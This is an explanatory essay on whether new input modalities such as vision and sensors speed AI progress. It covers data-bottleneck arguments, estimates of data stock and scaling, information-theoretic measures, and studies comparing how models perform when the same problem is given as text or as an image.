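The human computing figure is an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The communication figure is rounded up from an estimate of 60 bits a second for talking or reading. Lawrence compares a person to a racing car with a Formula 1 engine and tyres as narrow as a bicycle's. Very little of the power reaches the road, so the driver needs extraordinary control.

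To illustrate this control in people, he describes someone who comes home to find their partner sitting silently on the sofa. The partner's mother has been seriously ill. The person says nothing and goes to the kitchen to make the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears, because they now know the other person has understood. Almost no information has passed between them, and the exchange works only because each has a rich model of the other. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) makes a related argument about culture. It argues that people teach because they can't copy what they know into another brain, and that language may have come to build sentences from reusable parts for the same reason. Machines that can copy their data to each other might never develop teaching or this kind of language.

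Lawrence was still using similar numbers in slides from 2026, with 2,000 bits a minute for people and 600 billion for machines. The gap is so large that errors in the estimates hardly matter, but it does matter that his human figure covers language and leaves out sight. At ten million bits a second, one of the rates considered earlier for the optic nerves, the factor for humans would fall from 10^16 to 10^11. That is still ten billion times the computer's, but it means the narrow channel is the one between people. A camera instead widens the channel from the world into the system, and evolution has already made that channel fairly wide in humans.

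Nobody has shown that a narrow channel causes good abstraction, and engineers can add one anywhere in a system. Gemma 3 compresses sixteen patches into one vector, and LeCun's JEPA discards details that it cannot predict. A system with a hundred cameras could compress their input in a similar way. Lawrence's argument is a reason to doubt that more input will produce better concepts by itself, but not a reason to expect an extra sensor to harm a system that is built to compress what it receives.

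### What a model learns about images from text

Language models trained only on text can write programs that draw scenes with objects in roughly the right places. Researchers have trained image-recognition models on pictures made this way, and those models then worked on real photographs. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran over 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of processor time, to find out where this knowledge comes from.

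In a typical experiment, they trained a language model with three billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of text. They then attached an already trained image encoder, trained the connection on a million captioned images, and trained the combined system on 3.5 million instruction examples, about two million of which included images. They tested the result on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Only the initial training text changed from one model to the next, so differences in the scores should come from that text.

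When each model read only one kind of text, those trained on computer code did best, with an average of 32.1%, and those trained on biology did worst, with 29.8%. Han and colleagues then varied the mixture. More text involving reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the total. Text describing how things look helped at first, but the benefit soon ran out. With reasoning text held at 60% of the mixture, the averages were:

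| Share of text describing the visual world | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on picture questions | 31.9% | 32.4% | 32.7% | 32.5% | 32.4% | 31.6% |

These differences are small. The researchers also used only one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training), so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. The general pattern is more convincing than the exact peak at 15%.

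Han and colleagues paired their language models with three different image encoders, and the results differed between questions that mainly need reasoning and questions that mainly need accurate seeing. On tasks such as counting, judging spatial relations and answering science questions about diagrams, more reasoning text helped by a similar amount whichever encoder they used. On tasks such as reading small print, the effect varied with the encoder. When they removed the perception examples from the image training, scores on reading text and charts fell to 91% of their former level, while scores on knowledge questions fell only to 99%. Removing the reasoning examples instead left reading scores at 96%. But the perception set was three times as large as the reasoning set, so part of the contrast may come from how much data they removed.

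The researchers conclude that a model learns much of its visual reasoning from text, while its perception depends more on the encoder and on visual training. A further test weakly supports the claim about reasoning. The researchers asked models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-reasoning text rose from none to all of the training text, the share of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%. The explanations also became over six times as long, which may partly come from imitating code.

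These were small models with little training by commercial standards. On a new test that asked which of four objects or scenes was in a picture, the models trained on one kind of text scored between 27.0% and 29.8%, when guessing would give 25%. A larger experiment, which gives some reassurance, compared two models with seven billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One used a mixture chosen for language tasks and the other used a mixture with more reasoning text. The model with more reasoning text scored 38.6% on picture questions, against 37.3% for the other, and also did slightly better on language.

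The study shows that a language model already has much of what it needs to reason about pictures before it is trained on any, which helps explain why late fusion works with relatively little paired data. It does not show that text can replace pictures, because every system tested had an image encoder. Han and colleagues also warn that models can sometimes answer a question about a picture by guessing from the question's wording. They tested only still images, and think that knowledge useful for video might come from other kinds of text, such as stories.

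### Do text and images lead to the same place?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that as neural networks grow, models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's idea that visible things are imperfect copies of an ideal reality. On this view, text and photographs are both partial records of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out the world's structure from either.

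The usual test uses a collection of captioned pictures. A researcher gives the pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model trained only on text. For one picture, say of a cat on a wall, the researcher lists the twenty other pictures that the image model represents most similarly. The researcher then uses the language model's vectors to list the twenty other captions most similar to the cat's caption. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common, averaged over the collection. A high score means that the two models have learned something similar about how things resemble each other.

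Huh and colleagues found that larger vision and language models were more alike in which things they represented as close together. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) added that the structure the two kinds of model share reflects fine distinctions that people also make. If the trend continued until the representations matched, the choice of input would stop mattering, and developers might as well use text, the most convenient input.

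The agreement is still limited. Han and colleagues used the twenty-neighbour version of the test and found scores of around 0.05, which means the two lists shared about one entry in twenty. That is better than chance in a large collection (two random lists of twenty from a thousand pictures would share 0.4 entries on average), but most of the nearest neighbours still differ between models.

Some of the agreement also depends on how finely it is measured. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the collection grew from 1,024 examples to millions, agreement between image and language models dropped on short lists of fixed length but stayed stable on lists that grew to 1% of the collection. In a collection of a million, a 1% list has 10,000 entries, so the models can agree on it if they both put cats with cats. To agree on a short list, they must also match on which few cats look most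 like a given cat. On this evidence, text conveys broad categories well but fine detail poorly, and neither stronger language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

Researchers disagree about whether language models' representations still become more similar to those of vision models as language models improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the trend weakens for more recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues as long as the captions are clean and informative. Both could be right if poor captions have become the limiting factor, since a language model cannot represent a picture accurately from a caption that leaves out what the picture shows. The second study also found that separately trained image and text models can agree more closely than models trained to match images with text. But they still agreed much less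 than two image models or two text models did. If text and images led to the same representation, that difference should shrink towards zero.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement between models may be spurious correlation and recommends judging representations by what a system can do with them. Part of the agreement could also arise because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so collections of pictures and text may reflect the same human interests. Two models trained on them might then agree without either having discovered much about the world beyond those interests.

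### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind are a human comparison, because they learn about colour and much else about how things look through language. In 2019 the psychologists Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to arrange animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the blind participants were probably not just remembering descriptions they had heard. The pattern of disagreements suggested that they often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

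In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults understood how colour works in the world better than they knew the colours of particular things. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and thought two cars could easily differ. The two groups also gave similar reasons, and reasoned in the same way about invented objects.

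That gives some support to the idea that a good learner can pick up a lot about a sense from language. It is weaker evidence that text alone is enough, because blind people also touch, hear and move through the world. They can feel that a bird has feathers, and ask questions when a description confuses them. Their knowledge also doesn't give them the sense itself. A blind shopper who knows that bananas turn from green to yellow can't use that to pick out the ripe bunch on the shelf, and people who gain sight late in life still have to learn to use it.

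### Seeing at one remove

Both the language models and the blind participants learned about appearance largely from people who could see. Text contains visual knowledge only because billions of people looked at things and wrote about them, so sight was surely valuable, and text-only models are not evidence that intelligence never needed senses. But for a developer deciding whether to add a camera to a language model, the camera will add less if the text already contains what the writers learned from looking.

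The objection is stronger for what the writers left out. People mostly describe what they notice and have words for. They rarely write down the exact curve of a cat's back or how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, and no later processing can recover a detail that the description doesn't contain or imply. Text also doesn't record the current state of most individual things, such as what is in a particular fridge. For senses that people lack, there may be no body of descriptions to learn from until somebody builds an instrument and works out what its readings mean.

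It can be hard to tell whether an input lacks the information or a system has failed to find it. For example, a better ECG model might find some trace of the leaking pulmonary valves that Selivanov and colleagues' model hardly detected. But if the ECG contains no trace of them, the patient needs an ultrasound scan, no matter how much text about hearts the model was trained on.

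## The case that new inputs widen what AI can do but do not set the pace

According to the middle position, most new inputs make new tasks possible, but the pace of progress depends mainly on computing power and on how well systems learn. Ultrasound scans, for example, may help a model find leaking heart valves but are not expected to make it better at algebra. Someone who takes this position can agree with LeCun that sight carries information missing from text, and with Yudkowsky that a better thinker would learn much more from the text.

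The most detailed argument for this position is in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. The paper is about whether a shortage of training data would stop AI progress from becoming extremely fast. It contains little about new senses specifically, but much of its reasoning applies to them.

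### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought describes three ways a developer can run short of data. A developer lacks quantity if it needs more data of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It lacks quality if its examples show the right skills at too low a standard, as when a model learns mathematics from mediocre solutions. It lacks coverage if its data omits some knowledge or skill altogether. For instance, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one.

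A new modality mainly adds coverage, which follows almost directly from the definition by Parcalabescu and colleagues given earlier. Suppose a developer has every manual for a milling machine and then films people using one. The film shows what they do when the cutter starts to shake, which the manuals may leave out. It also repeats much of what is in the manuals, and that part adds only quantity.

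Forethought expects AI progress to go through three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI systems match human researchers at AI research. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", those systems rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre while computing power stays roughly constant. In the third, AI spreads through the economy and learns particular jobs.

Gaps in the data could delay the first phase significantly, because developers have plenty of code but few records of good research judgement. They could fill that gap by recording researchers' screens, which doesn't require a new kind of input. The second phase also happens on computers. Physical inputs become important mainly in the third phase, after the fastest progress. If Forethought is right about this order, cameras and touch sensors will affect which jobs AI can do but have little effect on how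 quickly it improves.

### A better learner first, new data later

Forethought's central argument starts from the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game by practising it. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it to study string theory.

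The next step is to find a much more efficient learning algorithm. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, so large improvements seem possible. AI researchers in a data centre could develop algorithms using tasks such as coding and mathematics, then test whether they also learn quickly in *World of Warcraft* or an obscure government IT system. They would keep the algorithms that transferred well and check them on a few physical tasks.

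Large amounts of physical data would come in only after that. An algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does would not need millions of recordings of every job. Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. Within four months they would have recorded 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

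These examples are stronger evidence that algorithms transfer to new domains than that efficient learning does. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for each game it was applied to, but it needed millions of practice games every time. The transformer also works on images, but the image encoder SigLIP 2, which is a transformer, trained on billions of examples. People do learn efficiently in new domains such as string theory, but they have already had two decades of seeing, touching and talking. Nobody has yet built an AI system that learns as efficiently as Forethought's argument requires.

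Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could even recognise such an algorithm. They would have to compare candidates on tests, and a test that stands in for a real job can mislead. For example, he says that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Forethought answers that developers will have some real tasks to check against. A small sample of these would probably expose an algorithm that fails completely outside the data centre, but would be less useful for telling a good algorithm from an excellent one.

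### Does the argument assume acceleration?

Forethought accepts that data problems would slow a software explosion and discusses two in detail. The first is that developers now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself. Forethought calls the second problem the paradigm tax. Models learned how the transformer works partly from the millions of posts and tutorials people have written about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such literature will exist, and a model that needs many examples will learn the new technique poorly.

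Forethought thinks progress would accelerate anyway, because these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. In its example, without these problems AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the times become six months and one and a half months, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

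In general, suppose the first step takes T months and each later step takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. With a constant slowdown c, step n takes:

c × T × q^(n−1)

The ratio between one step and the next is q, whatever the value of c. Progress accelerates if q is below 1 and slows down if q is above 1, with or without the data problem. So the argument assumes the acceleration it is used to defend. It shows that a constant slowdown would not remove the acceleration, but other work has to show that progress would accelerate in the first place.

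In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past trends that better AI researchers could outrun the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress accelerates if r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. But according to a forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accounting for limited computing power cuts the estimated r by a factor of about three, to below 1. Forethought itself says that r could be half as large if many improvements only work well in bigger training runs, and that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. It counts this as a shortage of computing power and leaves it out of its conclusion about data.

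A reader of the newsletter version raised another doubt, about whether an explosion could begin before AI learns about as efficiently as people do, since good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Forethought expects AI to reach that efficiency only late in the explosion. If the reader is right, AI has to reach it before the explosion begins, so the explosion can't be what produces it.

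It also matters that the slowdown is proportional. If each step instead required an extra three months to gather physical data, the four months and one month in Forethought's example would become seven and four, and a third step that would have taken a week would take over three months. Steps would never get shorter than three months, so data gathering would set the pace. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on AI research staying almost entirely digital.

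### How fast people can gather physical data

A thousand people working for four months do 333 years of work, so the figure of 300 years is correct as arithmetic. But they don't see what one person would see in 333 years, or even in one. If a thousand farmers in Europe start recording in January, they will finish in April, before the harvest. The recordings can't show whether the farmers chose the right seed, and more cameras won't help because the results don't exist until autumn.

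Reed argues more generally that efficient learning is useless where there is no data. For most jobs, he argues, the available text consists of descriptions and advice, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without the games. Some information also exists only after people act. A company finds out what customers will buy by offering it to them, and Reed doubts that any simulation could replace this.

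*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how Reed expects this to go at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips. Even if every employee wore a camera and narrated the job, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. These delays could add up to several years. The article also says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more data. Waymo didn't have the efficient algorithm that Forethought imagines, so the comparison doesn't refute Forethought's claim. But although a better algorithm might reduce the number of road tests, it would not make each test quicker.

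Forethought is more worried that companies will refuse to share their data, because many now buy AI tools on the promise that the developer will never train on their data. Developers could pay a high price for the data or train a separate model for each company. Separate models would slow learning because each would be trained on only one company's work.

The TSMC case also shows how a new input could affect the pace of AI progress. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, identifies electrical power and chip supply as the tightest limits on larger training runs. If recordings from chip factories helped AI systems speed up chip production, the extra chips could speed up AI progress. Most new inputs, such as heart signals, seem unlikely to affect the pace in this way.

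### Images, video and sound as extra training data

New kinds of input could also affect the pace by adding training data. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text exist, and that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. If images, video and sound could substitute for text, developers could keep enlarging their training sets for longer.

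In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens of text, and that the internet also holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, the images and video come to 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. These central estimates add up to about 1,000 trillion tokens, only double the text alone, although Epoch AI also suggested that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would triple the stock.

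The result depends heavily on the figure of 22 tokens. Epoch AI took it from an unusually efficient encoder and gave a range of 2 to 290. With 500 trillion tokens of text and 75 trillion of audio, the totals are:

| Tokens per image or second of video | Images and video, trillions of tokens | Whole stock compared with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1.2 times |
| 22 | 440 | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5.2 times |
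| 290 | 5,800 | 13 times |

Gemma 3 turns each picture into 256 tokens. A developer who switched from 22 tokens per picture to 256 would get almost twelve times as much "data" from the same photographs. The extra tokens preserve detail, but their number doesn't show whether the model learns anything useful from that detail.

Later work has raised the estimate without making it much firmer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, says that data in other modalities might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more. It adds that this would sustain scaling only if training on such data improved valuable abilities to match. At the time, models still did worse than people on picture questions that were simpler than the text questions the models could answer.

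Scientific data adds far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the world's protein and genetic sequences contain tens of trillions of tokens after duplicates are removed. The recordings Forethought proposes would add even less. At 22 tokens a second, a thousand people working full time for four months would produce about 55 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 15 trillion in the largest training sets known in 2024. That might be enough to teach a whole new job to a model that learns efficiently, but it would hardly increase the total amount of training data.

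### What a tripled stock would buy

Suppose that the stock really does triple. A 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla found that developers get the most from their computing power by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so data should grow as the square root of computation. If computation grows 4 times a year, data doubles every year. A developer who had just run out of text would use up a tripled stock when 2^t = 3, which is after about 1.6 years. For a stock k times as large and computation that grows by a factor of g each year, the time is:

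t = 2 × log k / log g

*AI in 2030* estimates that training computation grows 4 to 5 times a year. At 5 times a year, the tripled stock would last 1.4 years. Training sets for language models have grown 2.7 times a year, faster than the square-root rule implies, and at that rate the tripled stock would last 1.1 years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the growth of training computation slowed to that rate, the tripled stock would last 2.4 years. Even a tenfold stock would last only 3.3 years if training sets doubled in size each year. In each case, the extra data extends the existing trend but does not make it steeper.

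Developers can also keep improving models without images. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to produce trillions of tokens of generated data. It is uncertain how far this will work outside fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

The other calculation is how much tripling the stock of data would improve a model. In the scaling law given earlier, the data-limited part of the loss is B/D^β, so tripling the data multiplies it by 3^(−β). The Chinchilla study estimated β at 0.28, which means a cut of about 26%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed results for 240 of the study's models from a published chart and refitted the formula. It put β at 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, which means a cut of 33%.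 The estimates differ because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

But the data-limited part of the loss is already small for a model trained on all the text on the web. With 500 trillion tokens, it is about 0.009 under the new formula, compared with 1.82 for the part that no amount of data or model size removes. Tripling the data would lower the total loss by only about 0.003 under the new formula, or 0.007 under the original.

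Both figures are extrapolated very far, since the Chinchilla models trained on at most 500 billion tokens. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how unreliable such extrapolation can be. For four published sets of training runs, they found formulas that fitted the results at least as well as the formula from the standard method. When these formulas were extended to much larger models, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

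Both calculations also assume that an image token is worth as much as a text token. If tokens from other modalities are worth only a fraction w of a text token, a stock that triples on paper is really 1 + 2w times as large:

| Value of a non-text token, in text tokens | Effective stock | Time it lasts if data doubles yearly | Cut in data-limited loss (β = 0.28) | Cut in data-limited loss (β = 0.366) |
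|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.6 years | 26% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 year | 18% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 3 months | 5% | 6% |
| 0 | No change | None | None | None |

Training experiments can measure this value for text, but in 2024 Epoch AI judged that there was too little research on transfer between modalities to say whether such data would help. The value also depends on the task. An image token may be worth far more than a text token for recognising a face or reading an X-ray, even if it is worth almost nothing for learning algebra.

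## New information and translated information

How useful a non-text token is depends partly on whether it contains anything the model couldn't have worked out from its text. LeCun's case for sight and Yudkowsky's alien story differ on this point, and Claude Shannon's information theory can be used to state the disagreement exactly. It also helps explain why an input with no new information can still make a system more capable.

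### Measuring what an input adds

Suppose a factory machine has a fault on half of all days, and an AI system has to judge each morning whether today is one of them. Call the answer Y. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain the system is before it looks at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the machine had a fault on only one day in a hundred, the entropy would be 0.08 bit, because the answer would nearly always be "no fault".

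H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the system has seen an input A. The conditional mutual information between Y and a second input B, given A, is the further reduction that B brings:

I(Y; B | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, B)

This quantity is how uncertain someone who has A is about Y, minus how uncertain they would be if they also had B. It is zero when B adds nothing about Y to what A already shows.

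Let A be a microphone that gives the right verdict 75% of the time, whether or not there is a fault. After hearing its verdict, the system faces odds of 75 to 25, which is an entropy of 0.81 bit. The microphone has therefore supplied 0.19 bit. If engineers now turn its verdict from a beep into a coloured light, the remaining uncertainty is still 0.81 bit, so the light adds zero. This follows from the data processing inequality, which holds for any recoding f:

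I(Y; f(A)) ≤ I(Y; A)

No recoding of A contains more information about Y than A does, although a careless one may contain less.

Now the engineers add a heat sensor, B, which is right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with the microphone's. Four things can happen:

| Which sensors indicate a fault | How often | Chance of a fault | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 35% | 96.4% | 0.22 bit |
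| Neither | 35% | 3.6% | 0.22 bit |
| Only the microphone | 15% | 25% | 0.81 bit |
| Only the heat sensor | 15% | 75% | 0.81 bit |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.40 bit, so the heat sensor has added about 0.41 bit. It would have added 0.53 bit if used alone, but the microphone had already supplied some of the same information.

More information doesn't always produce more correct answers. The heat sensor alone is right 90% of the time, and adding the microphone doesn't raise that figure, because the best policy is still to follow the heat sensor whenever the two disagree. The microphone still adds 0.07 bit of information, which improves the estimates of risk. When the heat sensor indicates no fault, the risk of one is 10%, but the microphone separates those days into some with a risk of 3.6% and others with a risk of 25%. If missing a fault costs five times as much as a needless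 inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the risk is above one in six, so the engineers would now inspect on the 25% days. A benchmark that only counts right answers would show no benefit from the microphone.

H(Y | A) is the lowest average training loss that any model could reach when predicting Y from A, after converting bits to natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69). It roughly corresponds to the term E in a scaling law, which is the loss that scale cannot remove. New information can lower this minimum, while a translation leaves it unchanged but may help a model get closer to it or reach the same loss with less training.

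### Readings that work only together

Suppose instead that the machine fails when exactly one of two valves is open, a relation logicians call exclusive-or, and that each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Reading either valve alone supplies 0 bits about whether the machine has failed, because the odds of a fault are still even. Reading both supplies the full 1 bit, because together they determine whether the machine has failed.

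Testing a new sensor by itself can therefore overstate or understate how useful it is. The heat sensor provided 0.53 bit by itself but would add less than that to the microphone, while one valve reading would seem worthless if tested alone.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information in two inputs into four parts:

I(Y; A, B) = shared + unique to A + unique to B + combined

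The shared part is available from either input, while the combined part requires both. Adding B to A provides the part unique to B plus the combined part. For the valves, all the information is in the combined part. For the microphone and heat sensor, the split depends on how one defines "shared", because the ordinary measures give three equations for four unknowns. Researchers have proposed several definitions but have not agreed on one. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, nevertheless developed ways to estimate the four parts in real multimodal datasets.

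The combined part provides the best theoretical argument for expecting rapid gains. A system might already have most of what a task requires and improve abruptly when it gets the last missing reading. But this argument applies to one task at a time. The second valve reading makes faults on this machine perfectly predictable and doesn't help with anything the valves don't affect.

### What a limited reader can use

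Shannon's measures assume a reasoner who can extract everything an input contains. Suppose a clerk has an encrypted letter and the key to it. The decrypted letter contains nothing that the letter and key didn't already determine, so it adds 0 bits. But to a clerk who can't do the calculation, only the decrypted version is of any use. (If the clerk has no key, the key really is new information. In the strongest type of cipher, the letter and key are like the two valves, and neither reveals any of the message alone.)

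Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues (2020) built this limit into the mathematics in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start by choosing a family V of predictors that a reader could actually use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach with input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

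I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If the family contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and recoding an input can increase the information its predictors can use.

In the valve example, a reader who can only add up evidence must treat each open valve as shifting the odds of a fault by a fixed factor. No choice of factors works, because opening the second valve should raise the odds when the first is closed and lower them when the first is open. This reader can do no better than answer "50%" every day, so the two readings contain no usable information for it. If an engineer replaces them with one reading for whether the valves differ, the same reader can use the full 1 bit. Yudkowsky's sense for program code would bring a gain of this kind.

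A translator can also add information from elsewhere. When a radiologist describes an X-ray in words, the description draws on both the image and years of experience with other patients. For a system that lacks that experience, the description is partly new information. The inequality covers only recodings that could be made from A without any other information about Y.

### When a second modality provably helps

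A system also has to learn how to use an input from a limited number of examples. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021) studied this in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*. They assume that the best predictor of the answer is a hidden representation of the world that can be computed from the full set of modalities. They also assume that the model can represent this computation, that with more inputs it can still do anything it could do with fewer, and that training finds the best fit to the examples.

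Under these assumptions, a model trained on more modalities provably does at least as well as one trained on a subset, given enough data. Its advantage depends on how much better it recovers the hidden representation. The guarantee allows for an error that grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with more examples, so an extra modality can reduce performance when data is scarce.

Zhou Lu's *A Theory of Multimodal Learning* (2023) has a more surprising result, because in its basic setting the second modality need not contain any new information. Lu assumes that a learner can find a rule, called a connection, that predicts the second modality from the first. He also assumes heterogeneity, which roughly means that the answer is much easier to learn from both modalities together than from the first alone. For example, a learner could use captioned photographs to learn to write captions,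 then learn the simple step from caption to category. It could then classify photographs that have no captions.

Lu proves that the guaranteed limit on the error can then be smaller by a factor that grows as fast as the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that factor could be around 100. But the proof compares worst-case guarantees, and actual models often do much better than their guarantees. A real pair of modalities may also fail to meet the proof's assumptions, since nobody could predict, for example, a heat image from a photograph taken in the dark.

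Neither theorem guarantees that ordinary training will find the good solution. In *Modality Competition* (2022), Huang, Lin and colleagues analysed a simple network and showed that when it trains on two modalities together, they can compete, so that the network learns to use only one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real models use a second format well.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

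Researchers can isolate the effect of format by giving a model the same problem once as text and once as a picture. A perfect reasoner would score the same on both, so any difference in scores comes from how well the model can use the information in each format.

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this for geometry in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (MLLMs are multimodal large language models). Their test, MathLens, has 926 problems. Each starts as a list of symbolic facts, such as "angle ABC is 50 degrees", which software turns into a complete description in words and into a newly drawn diagram. The researchers removed from the question any fact that also appears in the diagram, so the model can't skip the diagram. They tested seven families of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and six larger models. These are some of the scores:

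| Model | Text | New diagram | Original diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 84.1% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9% | 41.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, base version | 40.0% | 44.7% | 44.6% |

Most models did much better with text. The base version of GLM-4.1V was an exception, but the version trained with reinforcement learning also did better with text, at 69.2% against 59.9%. Some models did slightly better with the original human-drawn diagrams than with the new ones, perhaps because they had seen similar drawings in training.

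Better reasoning on text doesn't fully carry over to diagrams. When developers trained one seven-billion-parameter model on written examples of reasoning, its score on the text problems rose from 38.9% to 66.2%, but its score on the new diagrams rose only from 33.2% to 38.7%. Further training with pictures and rewards raised the diagram score to 43.7%. The gap between the two scores grew from about 6 points to 27, even though the text and diagrams contained the same facts.

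To check whether the models were misreading the diagrams, Chung and colleagues asked them about individual facts, with around seven questions per problem. On the ten types of fact, o3 scored between 92.8% and 100%. In many of the remaining failures, a model read the facts correctly and could solve the text version, but still got the diagram version wrong. The researchers attribute these failures to trouble combining seeing and reasoning, which they call integration, though they caution that some may be misreadings their questions missed. Small error rates also compound, so a model that reads each fact correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would read all seven correctly in only about 70% of problems.

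The gap is much larger in CrossMath, a set of 250 number puzzles that Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?* Each puzzle is a grid of crossing equations with missing numbers, and solving one equation supplies a number for the next. The model receives the grid as a text table, as a picture, or as both, and human checkers confirmed that the versions matched. The researchers tested models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest, Qwen3.5-Plus, had these scores:

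| Format | Missing numbers correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| Picture | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Both | 85.2% | 74.8% |

Xu and colleagues argue that misreading isn't the main cause, because the models make few errors when they only have to copy the picture into a table. They also point out that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. For pictures, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 42.3% on numbers that take one step to 5.9% on those that take four or more. This second point is weaker evidence, because numbers that take more steps depend on more printed numbers, so a constant rate of misreading would also cause more errors in them.

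The researchers trained the nine-billion-parameter version on 5,000 puzzle pictures with worked solutions, then with rewards for correct answers. After training, it solved 50.4% of whole puzzles from pictures, up from 3.2%. The network must therefore have been receiving much of the relevant information from the pictures before this training. But it also improved on the text versions, from 44.0% to 76.4%, so a gap of 26 points remained between text and pictures.

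### Pictures of text, and other notations

The simplest translation of a text is an image of it. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares mathematics problems in three forms: the original text, an image of it, and text extracted from the image. All the models did worse with the image than with the original. If a model does well with the extracted text, the image must have been legible, so the remaining loss arises when the model tries to reason directly from the image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) also found that seven models did worse when they were given text as an image. It links the drop mainly to shorter chains of reasoning, though this doesn't prove that the shorter reasoning caused the errors.

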